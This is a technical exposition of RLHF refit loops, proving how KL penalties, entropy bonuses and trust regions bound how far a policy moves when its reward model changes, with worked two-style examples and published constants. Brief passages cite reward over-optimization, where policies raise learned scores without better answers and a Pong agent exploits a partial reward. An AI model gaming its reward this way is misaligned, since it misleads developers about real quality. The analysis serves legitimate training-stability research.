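# KL penalties, entropy bonuses and trust regions as bounds on a policy's sensitivity to reward

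## Why the size of a policy's reaction to reward matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, which here is each possible answer to a prompt. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, how often one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73 percent of them. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages,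 so the natural measure of a reward's size is its *span*, the highest score minus the lowest.

Training changes the policy's answers, but the reward model has learned only from the old ones. Developers therefore often collect comparisons on the new answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again. This cycle, called the *refit loop*, may settle or swing back and forth, depending largely on how far the policy moves when the scores change a little. Several common parts of training help prevent large movements: a penalty for leaving a reference policy, a bonus for randomness, and a limit on the size of each update. Whether they restrain the policy enough for the loop to settle, and with what drawbacks, is largely a mathematical question.

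### The refit loop in practice

An early experiment in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) showed the need for refitting. Some game-playing agents trained on a reward predictor that received human comparisons only at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, so volleys were extremely long. The predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent had maximized that part.

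In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran the loop on a language model. They fitted the reward model once before training the policy and 19 more times during training, each time from a fresh start on all the labels gathered so far, including labels on the current policy's answers. Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries of online posts to those of a policy trained on a fixed reward model 71 percent of the time. On simpler style tasks, refitting made no clear difference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed "iterated online RLHF". According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both Anthropic's team and the makers of Meta's Llama 2 typically completed a turn of the loop every week.

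Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, wrote the loop out as an algorithm and studied four turns of it, using a larger reward model to simulate the human raters. In each turn, the latest policy writes two answers per prompt, the simulated rater picks one, and the developer fits a new reward model and trains the policy on its scores. When they pooled the data from all turns and restarted the policy from the same point each time, the learned scores came closer to the simulated rater's. The policy still over-optimized somewhat, raising its score without improving its answers, and the gains flattened after about three turns. Four turns are too few to show whether such a loop converges.

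Newer RLHF loops update much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared a loop that refits every 400 batches of 64 prompts with one that updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch. The full version of the fast loop, which also seeks out informative comparisons, needed fewer than 20,000 simulated comparisons to match what a single round of RLHF achieved with 200,000. They report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. To remedy this, they added a small positive constant to each training signal, on top of a KL penalty that pulls the policy toward a moving average of its past parameters. The collapse shows that fast refitting can fail in practice, but they do not attribute it to an overreacting policy, so it is not direct evidence for that explanation.

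### Two answer styles

As a toy example, suppose a prompt can be answered in two styles, A and B, and the policy uses A with probability p. Raters like the two styles equally at first, but heavy use of a style exposes its weaknesses, so each refit lowers a style's score in proportion to how often the last policy used it. If k is the strength of this effect in points, the refitted scores are −kp for A and −k(1 − p) for B, so A's score minus B's is k(1 − 2p).

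Let k be 1 and let the first policy use A 60 percent of the time. The refit gives A a score of −0.6 and B a score of −0.4. A *pure maximizer*, a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action, now uses B every time. The next refit gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −1, so the maximizer switches entirely to A. It switches back to B after the following refit and continues to alternate indefinitely.

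Making the refits gentler does not stop the maximizer from swinging between styles. With k at 0.001, the scores of A and B differ by at most 0.001, but the maximizer still uses only the style with the higher score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters are nearly indifferent at a lead of 0.001, preferring the leading style 50.025 percent of the time.

A more gradual policy uses A with probability 0.5 when the scores are level, plus 0.1 for each point by which A leads or minus 0.1 for each point by which it trails. With k at 1 and the same start, successive values of p are 0.6, 0.48, 0.504 and 0.4992. Each turn of the loop multiplies p's distance from 0.5 by −0.2. The *loop gain*, the size of the factor by which one turn multiplies a small disturbance, is therefore 0.2. A policy that the loop returns unchanged is a *stable policy*, and here that is p = 0.5. A stable policy is not necessarily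 a good one, because the loop would settle in the same way if both styles shared a fault that raters never notice.

### Measuring the reaction

We need a distance between policies to say whether a reaction is large or small. For example, we could compare a policy that chooses A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to the even policy, which chooses each with probability 0.5.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no answer in common, and here it is 0.4.

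The *KL divergence* of a policy from a reference policy is the average, under the first policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's. The KL divergence of the uneven policy from the even one is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.368. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.511. The divergence is infinite if the first policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference.

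*Entropy* measures how spread out a single policy is. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the action it picks. The even policy has an entropy of 0.693, the uneven one 0.325, and a pure maximizer that always picks A has 0. A policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy always equals the maximum entropy minus the policy's own entropy, so the difference between the first two values, 0.368, is the KL divergence just computed.

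A map's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For the map from reward to policy, this constant is the policy's *sensitivity*. A map with a finite constant cannot jump. The pure maximizer has no finite constant. If A leads by 0.001 and the rewards change so that B leads by 0.001, the gap changes by 0.002 and the policy changes by a total variation distance of 1, a ratio of 500. With leads of a millionth, the ratio is 500,000.

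Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the jump is general. The proof concerns an agent that acts over many steps and multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. The best achievable long-run values change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in reward, but the action that maximizes them can change abruptly. If one action is strictly best, a small enough change in reward leaves the choice the same, but if several actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can alter it. Splitting the probability evenly among m tied actions does not remove the jump, because a tiny change that makes one of them best still moves the policy by (m − 1)/m in total variation distance, which is one half for two actions and nine tenths for ten.

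To prove this, Xu adds a tiny bump to the long-run value of one tied action, making it the only optimal one, and then solves for the reward that would produce those values. That reward differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times the bump, so an arbitrarily small change in reward can produce a policy change of the same size. Xu argues that ties are common for language models, since many chains of reasoning can end in the same correct answer and earn the same reward. Exact ties are less plausible when a network produces the scores, but near-ties can also lead to a large policy change if an ordinary refit is large enough to reverse the order, as every refit is in the two-style loop.

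### The condition for convergence

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) analyzed loops of this kind in general. A developer deploys a predictive model, the deployment changes the data, and the developer refits the model to the new data. In one of their examples, a bank charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

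The theorem uses three constants. The data are *ε-sensitive* if changing the deployed model's parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The refitting loss is *μ-strongly convex* in the parameters if it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature μ, so it has a unique minimum. It is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L times any change in the parameters or in a data point.

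The argument follows a disturbance once around the loop. Deploy two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the two refitting losses differ by at most Lεd. In a valley of curvature μ, a gradient shift of that size can move the minimum by at most Lεd/μ. If G(θ) stands for the parameters that come out of refitting after the deployment of θ, then

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εL/μ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

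When εL/μ is below 1, each refit brings any two starting models closer together, and repeated refitting converges to a unique stable model. A smaller ratio guarantees faster convergence. At 0.5, four refits cut the distance to the stable model to less than a tenth of its initial value, while at 0.99 the same reduction can take about 230 refits.

The condition is sufficient, and the same paper shows that no weaker condition on these constants guarantees convergence. When εL/μ is 1 or more, refitting never converges in some cases, though a particular loop may still settle. The paper also gives an example in which the response jumps. The outcome is 1 if the deployed model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the refitted model alternates between 1 and 0 forever, much as the pure maximizer alternates between styles.

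Above the threshold, even finding a stable model can be hard. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a proof that the task is PPAD-hard, which puts it among fixed-point problems with no known efficient algorithm. The paper avoids this obstacle by letting the developer draw at random from a set of models, since such a mixture can be stable on average without any limit on sensitivity. This does not make the individual models stable, so a developer who wants one reward model and one policy still needs the older condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. A pure maximizer also acts on a cutoff, at a score gap of zero.

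Wolf and colleagues point out that in RLHF the reward model corresponds to the deployed model, and the policy is part of how the data responds to it. The constants μ and L describe the refitting of the reward model. The logistic loss common for reward models is not strongly convex in general, and usually needs an added penalty on the parameters to make it so. The constant ε covers the whole chain from reward-model parameters to scores, from scores to policy (the policy's sensitivity), and from policy to the answers that raters see.

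The two-style loop is an instance of this framework. If the reward model has one parameter, A's lead over B, and is fitted by minimizing half the squared error between that parameter and the lead that raters reveal, then μ and L are both 1. In this case, ε is 2k times the change in p per point of lead. For the gradual policy, εL/μ is 0.2, the loop gain found above, but no finite ε exists for the pure maximizer.

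### Restraints on the policy

A *KL penalty* subtracts from the expected reward β times the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The *penalty strength* β sets how much the expected reward must rise to offset a given divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In some runs, a controller raised or lowered β to reach a target divergence.

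An *entropy bonus* adds β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward. By the identity above, this is a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, up to a constant. With two styles, it favors an even split and penalizes using only one.

A *trust region* limits how far a single update may move the policy. The best-known approximation is *clipping*, used in the training algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c times its old value. If the old policy used A half the time and c is 0.2, the incentive to use A more often stops at 60 percent. The next update applies the same range to the new policy's probabilities.

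In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the 2026 training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit the KL penalty, and that developers now put more effort into limiting drift from the policy that generated the training samples. A guarantee that depends on a penalty toward a fixed reference policy does not apply to such runs.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the convergence condition generally fails in RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. This is true of a policy that only maximizes reward, but their training objective also contained a KL penalty (β = 0.0001), and they don't account for its effect. A penalty can make repeated retraining converge. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for an agent whose environment reacts to its behavior, using a strong enough quadratic penalty on how often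 the agent takes each action in each state.

The claim to test is therefore that a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a trust region caps ε by design. With a fixed KL penalty, for instance, the best policy smoothly reweights the reference policy according to the reward, and a more capable optimizer only gets closer to that policy. If the claim holds and the cap is below μ/L, a capable optimizer need not violate the convergence condition.

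## Why a fixed KL penalty or entropy bonus makes the response smooth

With a fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy has an explicit formula, which gives a bound on how far the policy can move when the reward changes. The bound holds for any reference policy and any number of possible answers. It depends on the size of the reward change relative to the penalty strength β, so with a weak penalty the policy's response is still smooth but can be very large.

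### The best policy under a penalty

Fix a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π₀(y) the reference policy's probability and r(y) the answer's score. The developer wants the policy that maximizes

(average of r(y) under π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the usual RLHF objective, averaged over prompts. If the policy is free to treat each prompt separately, each prompt is its own small problem, with the solution

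π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check that nothing does better, take logarithms and solve for the score: r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Put this into the objective. The penalty is β times the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

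The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy, and any other policy's objective is lower by exactly β times its divergence from π\*.

Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes this as tilting the reference policy toward answers with high reward. An answer that has zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its score. For any two other answers a and b,

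ln(π\*(a)/π\*(b)) = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

Every β points of reward by which a leads b therefore multiply the odds of a over b by e, about 2.72. An answer that the reference gives once in a million times must lead all the others by about 13.8β points to be given half the time. When β is 0.5, that is 6.9 points, a lead that would win 99.9 percent of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The required lead falls to 0.69 points when β is 0.05, enough to win about two comparisons in three.

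In the two-style example, with a reference policy that uses both styles equally, A's probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−g/β)), where g is A's lead. This S-shaped curve replaces the pure maximizer's jump, and its slope when the scores are equal is 1/(4β). With β at 2.5, that slope is 0.1 per point of lead, the same as the gradual policy's. With β at 0.001, the curve is still smooth, but a lead of just 0.001 raises A's probability from 50 to 73 percent.

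### How far the optimum can move

Suppose a refit changes the score of each answer from r(y) to r(y) + h(y), while β and the reference policy stay the same. Let Δ be the largest change in any score, up or down, and let π and π′ be the best policies before and after. The formula implies that π′(y) is proportional to π(y) exp(h(y)/β). We can therefore compute the new policy from the old policy, the score changes and β, without using the reference policy.

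The odds of any set of answers S, such as all the answers that contain an apology, are the probability of an answer inside S divided by the probability of one outside it. The refit multiplies the weight of each answer in S by at most exp(max h/β), and the weight of each answer outside S by at least exp(min h/β). The odds therefore grow by at most a factor of exp((max h − min h)/β), so the log-odds rise by at most span(h)/β, where span(h) = max h − min h. Swapping the old and new policies in this argument shows that the log-odds also fall by at most span(h)/β.

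It remains to turn log-odds into probability. An event with log-odds u has probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The slope of this curve is the probability times one minus the probability, which is never more than 1/4. So the probability of S changes by at most span(h)/(4β). The argument works for every S, so the total variation distance obeys the same limit. If no score moves by more than Δ, the span of the change is at most 2Δ, and

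total variation distance between π and π′ ≤ span(h)/(4β) ≤ Δ/(2β).

The policy's sensitivity is therefore at most 1/(2β) when the change in reward is measured by the largest change in any score. The bound that uses the span is slightly more useful for RLHF, because a shift that raises every score equally has a span of zero and leaves the policy unchanged.

The proof holds for any reward model and any number of answers, but only at an exact optimum with a fixed β and reference. It doesn't cover the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to adjust β. If A leads by 0.1 and the controller halves β from 0.1 to 0.05, A's share rises from 73 to 88 percent without any change in reward. If the reference follows the policy, like the moving average used by Asghari and colleagues, changes in the reference also shift the log-odds.

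The linear bound is slightly pessimistic, because the S-shaped curve has a slope of 1/4 only at its midpoint. The steepest stretch of a given length is the one centered there. If the log-odds travel a distance v along that stretch, from −v/2 to v/2, the probability rises by tanh(v/4). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, nearly equals its argument when the argument is small, and levels off at 1. With v = span(h)/β, the exact worst case is

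total variation distance ≤ tanh(span(h)/(4β)).

Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove a general form of this inequality. They compare two distributions by their *Hilbert distance*, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the odds of one outcome against another differ between the two distributions. The total variation distance is at most tanh of a quarter of the Hilbert distance. For two penalized optima with the same β and reference, the Hilbert distance is span(h)/β.

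Two actions are enough to reach the limit. Suppose the reference policy uses styles A and B equally, and A's reward score is 0.1 below B's. Refitting the reward model adds 0.1 to A's score and subtracts 0.1 from B's, so A now leads by 0.1. At β = 0.5, A's share of the policy's responses rises from 45 to 55 percent, a total variation distance of almost exactly 0.10. At β = 0.05, it rises from 12 to 88 percent, a distance of 0.76. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same refit raises A's predicted win rate against B from 47.5 to 52.5 percent.

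| β | Linear bound, Δ/(2β), for Δ = 0.1 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 2.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 0.9999 |

The distance between two policies is at most 1, so the linear bound gives no information when β is 0.05 or lower, and the exact bound gives almost none by 0.02. At the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used, guaranteeing a shift of at most 0.10 would require that a refit change no score by more than 0.00002.

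Most refits won't produce the worst case, which requires raising the scores on one half of the policy's probability mass and lowering them on the other half, all by the full amount. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) derives the linear bound by differentiating the formula, and the same calculation gives the typical response. For score changes h that are small compared with β, each probability changes by π(y)(h(y) − h̄)/β, where h̄ is the average score change under the current policy. The total variation distance is therefore about 1/(2β) times the average absolute deviation of h from h̄. If a refit changes the scores of nearly all the answers the policy gives by around 0.01, and those of a few rare ones by 0.1, the response is closer to the bound for 0.01 than to the bound for 0.1.

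A concentrated policy also responds less to changes in reward. Suppose a policy gives one answer 99 percent of the time, and a refit lowers that answer's reward slightly and raises all the others equally. The answer's probability shifts only about 4 percent as much as it would if it had started at 50 percent. Policies are most sensitive near ties, where a pure maximizer jumps from one answer to another. Cohen and Fausti give a tighter bound for a known starting distribution, but they note that it often helps little when there are many outcomes, because some group of outcomes is likely to have close to the worst-case starting probability. A language model that can word an answer in thousands of ways has many such groups.

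### Entropy bonuses and other regularizers

For an entropy bonus, the reference is the uniform policy. Every π₀(y) is then equal and cancels from the formula, leaving

π\*(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / (sum of exp(r/β) over all answers).

This is the *softmax* of the scores at temperature β. The proof above holds for any reference, so the bound is again Δ/(2β), or tanh(span(h)/(4β)) exactly.

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus limit the policy's reaction to a change in reward equally well, but the policies they produce can be very different. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Under the uniform reference implied by an entropy bonus, a sensible answer's reward would have to exceed that of the other strings by about 1,082β for the policy to give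 that answer half the time. A pretrained reference model already favors fluent text, so a KL penalty toward it starts from a usable policy.

The smoothness is an instance of a more general principle. A *regularizer* is a function of the policy that the developer subtracts from the expected reward. If it is strongly convex, the best policy is unique and its response to reward has a finite Lipschitz constant. In *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) took this fact from convex analysis and from work by Mensch and Blondel in 2018, and traced the idea of a smoothed maximum to Nesterov in 2005. Their contribution was a theory of reinforcement learning that applies the principle to problems with many steps, for any strongly convex regularizer.

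The reason is short enough to give in full. Let the regularizer have curvature κ, meaning that it is κ-strongly convex, and let π and π′ be the best policies for rewards r and r′, a distance d apart. Curvature makes the objective fall away from its peak at least as fast as (κ/2)d². So under r, π beats π′ by at least (κ/2)d², and under r′, π′ beats π by at least as much. Add the two inequalities. The regularizer terms cancel, and

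κd² ≤ sum over y of (r(y) − r′(y))(π(y) − π′(y)).

If we measure d as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all answers, the right-hand side is at most Δ times d, and dividing by d gives d ≤ Δ/κ. *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) states the same constant, 1/κ, for a broad class of regularizers.

For the entropy bonus, the regularizer is β times the negative entropy. *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) proves that negative entropy has a curvature of 1 when distance is the sum of absolute differences, so κ is β here. Total variation distance is half of that sum, which gives Δ/(2β) again. A KL penalty differs from negative entropy only by the average of −ln π₀(y) under the policy. That term is linear in the policy, so it adds no curvature, which also explains why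 the reference does not affect the constant.

Not every strongly convex regularizer would work as well. Geist and his coauthors also discuss one equal, up to a constant, to half the sum of the squared probabilities. With two styles and a strength of β, its best policy uses A with probability 0.5 + g/(2β), limited to between 0 and 1. The gradual policy in the two-style example is this policy with β = 5.

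With n possible answers, however, the curvature of this regularizer, measured in summed absolute differences, is only 1/n, so the bound on total variation distance becomes nΔ/(2β). A policy reaches this bound if all scores start equal, then half rise by a small Δ and the other half fall by Δ, because each of the n probabilities moves by Δ/β. For a language model, n is so large that the bound does not restrain the policy.

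The KL penalty and the entropy bonus avoid the problem because their constant does not grow with the number of answers. Akbaş and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the explicit softmax calculation, whose constant doesn't grow with the number of actions, and a general argument in earlier work on the same class of games, which gave a constant that grows with the square root of that number.

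### Decisions over many steps

An agent that acts repeatedly can react more strongly, because a change in reward affects it at every future step. Xu, who proved that ties can make such an agent's policy jump, also shows that an entropy bonus removes the jump. If the bonus has strength β at every step and no reward changes by more than Δ, the best policy in each state moves by at most

Δ / (2β(1 − γ))

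in total variation distance.

The proof tracks how a change in reward affects the agent's long-run values. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. Without a bonus, the value of a state is the value of its best action. With a bonus, it is a smoothed maximum, β times the logarithm of the sum of exp(value/β) over the actions. If no input to the smoothed maximum changes by more than some amount, neither does its output. So a reward change of Δ contributes Δ at the current step, at most γΔ through the next, γ²Δ through the one after, and so on, for a total of at most Δ/(1 − γ). Geist and colleagues had already established this contraction property for regularized problems in general. In each state the best policy is a softmax of the long-run values, so the bound for a single decision applies with Δ/(1 − γ) in place of Δ.

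The extra factor is 100 at γ = 0.99, so to hold the shift to 0.10 when rewards change by up to 0.1, β would have to be 50, against 0.5 for a single decision. The bound needs this factor, as a simple example shows. An agent chooses once between two corridors and then walks along the chosen one forever. If a refit raises every reward in the first corridor by Δ and lowers every reward in the second by Δ, the difference between the values of the two choices changes by 2Δ/(1 − γ). When the two choices are nearly tied and Δ is small, the policy moves by almost exactly the amount the bound allows.

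Xu's theorem also covers a policy that learns from several reward models at once, such as one for mathematics and another for safety. It assumes the policy acts on a weighted average of them, with weights that can depend on the situation but not on the rewards. Δ is then the largest change in any of the models. If the weights depend on the rewards, the bound no longer follows.

#### Why whole answers need no horizon factor

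A language model doesn't need the horizon factor if the reward model scores only the finished answer and there is no discounting, even though it writes the answer one token at a time, often over hundreds of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the score arrives at the end and the penalty is spread over the tokens. Each token contributes β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

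The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so these logarithms add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer. The average of that log-ratio under the policy is the KL divergence between two distributions over complete answers. The objective is therefore the same as if the policy made one choice from a list of complete answers, and the bound for a single decision applies regardless of the answer's length. The same reasoning covers an undiscounted entropy bonus at every token, because the token entropies add up, on average, to the entropy of the complete answer.

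The calculation also works token by token. The best policy weights the reference probability of each possible next token by exp(V/β), where V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the answer after that token. If a refit changes every final score by at most Δ in either direction, V also changes by at most Δ, however many tokens remain. The bound therefore holds for the distribution of each next token as well as for the distribution of complete answers. The shifts at individual tokens cannot add up to more than the bound on the complete answer, because they all come from a single change in the final score.

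The bound would depend on the answer's length if the reward model scored every token. If a refit could change each score by Δ, the total for an answer of T tokens could change by TΔ. Dividing the penalty by the answer's length has a similar effect. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a nominal β of 0.5 would restrain the policy only as much as a β of 0.0005 would without the division.

### Rare answers

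A limit on total variation distance constrains rare answers only weakly. A limit of 0.10 would by itself allow an answer's probability to rise from one in a million to one in ten. The formula for the best policy gives a much stronger limit, which comes from research on privacy.

An algorithm is *differentially private* if changing one person's record in its data can change the probability of any result by at most a set factor. A standard way to achieve this is the *exponential mechanism*, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. It picks a result at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of a scaled score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, except that it also multiplies by the reference probability. They prove that the reference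 probability does not change the guarantee. If changing one record moves no score by more than Δ, the logarithm of each answer's probability moves by at most 2Δ/β.

The optimal policy gives y probability π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If no reward changes by more than Δ, the numerator changes by at most a factor of exp(Δ/β). Z is a sum of such terms, so it changes by at most the same factor, and the probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2Δ/β). This holds whether the change in reward comes from one record or from a refit.

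With Δ at 0.1 and β at 0.5, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1.5. At β = 0.05, where half or more of the policy's behavior might change, the factor is 55, so a one-in-a-million answer could become at most a 55-in-a-million answer. The bound is therefore useful to a developer worried about rare but serious failures, even when the penalty is too weak to limit common behavior. At β = 0.01, however, the factor is nearly 500 million, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

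Zhang and colleagues note that their privacy guarantee covers a single sampled answer and weakens with each additional one. This is less of a problem for the refit loop, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the policy but doesn't change the policy itself.

They also prove a version for the case where some answers change in score by more than Δ. It requires the policy to give these answers very small total probability, and it adds a correspondingly small term to the bound. The answers must be rare both before and after the change, but a large increase in score can itself make a rare answer common. At β = 0.05, adding 0.69 to the score of a one-in-a-million answer raises its probability to about one half. A developer who checks only how much a refit changes the scores of typical answers could miss this.

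### Reconciling the published constants

The literature contains different constants for essentially the same result, mostly because each work measures the changes in reward and in the policy differently.

| Measure of the reward change | Measure of the policy change | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, Δ | Total variation distance | Δ/(2β) | Xu, for a single decision |
| Largest change, Δ | Sum of absolute differences | Δ/β | Akbaş and colleagues |
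| Span | Total variation distance | tanh(span/(4β)) | Cohen and Fausti |
| Largest change, Δ | Log-probability of any answer | 2Δ/β | Zhang and colleagues |

The results of Xu and of Akbaş and colleagues are identical, because total variation distance is half the sum of absolute differences. Cohen and Fausti's "total variation norm" is also the full sum, so some of their formulas have an extra factor of 2.

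The privacy result includes a factor of two because it uses the largest change in any score instead of the span, which would be more exact. The log-probability of an answer moves by at most span(h)/β. The span reaches 2Δ only if some scores rise by Δ while others fall by Δ. If every score rises by between 0 and Δ, the limit is Δ/β. For this reason, *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) restates the exponential mechanism in terms of the range of the scores, which avoids the question of whether to include the factor of two. A related definition in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) limits how far the relative odds of two results can change, and it agrees with ordinary differential privacy to within a factor of two.

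*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the softmax at temperature 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and that no smaller constant holds, when the same norm measures the input and the output. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1, and one had claimed 1/4. At temperature β the constant is 1/(2β). The value 1/4 is correct only as a bound on how fast one action's probability can change with that action's own score at temperature 1.

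Nair's bound has the same constant as Xu's, 1/(2β), but measures change differently. If the norm is the largest change in any entry, Nair's theorem limits how much the probability of each single answer can change, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among 1,000 answers, β is 0.5, and a refit raises half of the scores by 0.1 and lowers the rest by 0.1. No single probability changes by more than about 0.0002, but the raised half goes from 50 to nearly 60 percent of the total. If the norm is instead the sum of all the changes, the reward change in this example is 100, and the theorem allows a total variation distance of up to 50, even though that distance can't exceed 1. The refit loop needs the mixed measure, which compares total variation distance with the largest score change, because raters see answers from the policy's whole distribution.

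## How large a reward change a refit can produce

The developer sets the penalty strength β, but Δ, the largest change in any answer's score, depends on the comparisons and on what the reward model learns from them. Δ covers every answer the policy could give, including kinds that raters have hardly seen. A numerical limit on how much the policy changes therefore requires a limit on Δ, but a single label can sometimes make Δ large.

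### From one label to the policy

Zhang and colleagues, whose privacy guarantee limits the change in an answer's log-probability, also work out how much one rater's label can change the scores. They assume a linear reward model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. A neural reward model fits this description if refitting changes only its last layer. Each answer's feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, so no two scores differ by more than 2B.

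Flipping one label changes the gradient of the refitting loss by exactly z, the difference between the feature vectors of the two compared answers. Since z has length at most 2, the weights move by at most 2/μ if the loss has curvature of at least μ. The smoothness bound then limits how much the resulting change in scores can change the policy.

| Link | Premise | Largest effect of one flipped label |
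|---|---|---|
| Label to weights | Loss has curvature μ | Weights move by 2/μ |
| Weights to scores | Features have length at most 1 | Δ = 2/μ |
| Scores to policy | Fixed β and reference, exact optimum | Total variation distance of 1/(βμ) |

The loss here is a sum over all comparisons, so μ grows with the data, but each comparison adds curvature only along its own z. Let m be the sum of the squared differences between compared answers along whichever feature direction has the smallest such sum. If compared answers hardly ever differ in some respect, m is small and the data have thin *coverage*. The curvature that a comparison adds is also proportional to the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the score gap g, which is 1/(2 + e^g + e^−g). This is lowest at the largest possible gap, 2B, so the effect of one label on the policy is at most

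total variation distance ≤ (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)) / (βm).

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues gives the same scaling for the log-probability of any answer. If every direction gains coverage in proportion to the number of comparisons n, the effect of one label shrinks as 1/(βn). But a refit can change many labels at once. If it changes a fixed fraction of them, the number of changed labels grows with n, and the limit on their combined effect stops shrinking.

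The numerator is 9.5 when B is 1, 57 when B is 2 and 2,983 when B is 4. It grows this quickly because win rates barely differ between large leads. An answer that leads by 8 points wins 99.97 percent of comparisons, and one that leads by 10 wins 99.995 percent. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, for whether an answer ends with an apology, and raters compare 1,000 pairs that differ only in this. The fitted weight is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Going from 500 wins to 501 raises the weight by 0.004, while going from 990 to 991 raises it by 0.106, about 27 times as much. At 1,000 wins there is no finite best weight, so only the limit B stops the score from growing.

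Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace a related problem to the same flat part of the curve. Guarantees for earlier online RLHF algorithms required a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Some of these algorithms compare each new answer with one from a weak reference model, so the new answer nearly always wins and the label gives little information about how to improve it. Chen and colleagues instead take the second answer from a recent version of the policy, updated at intervals. With this change and a bonus for exploring answers that raters might prefer, the required number grows only polynomially. Their theorem concerns the number of comparisons, not sensitivity, but pairs with close rewards would also increase μ because they fall on the steep part of the curve.

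### How optimization thins the coverage

Optimization moves the policy toward answers that the old data lacked. Suppose a developer collects 20,000 comparisons from a policy that writes one answer in 10,000 in verse. About four of the 40,000 answers are in verse. If two of the four beat a prose answer, a reward model with a separate weight for verse scores the two forms equally. Changing one label, so that verse wins three times out of four, gives verse a lead of ln 3, or 1.10 points. At β = 0.1, this raises the odds of verse by a factor of 59,049, and the best policy now writes 86 percent of its answers in verse.

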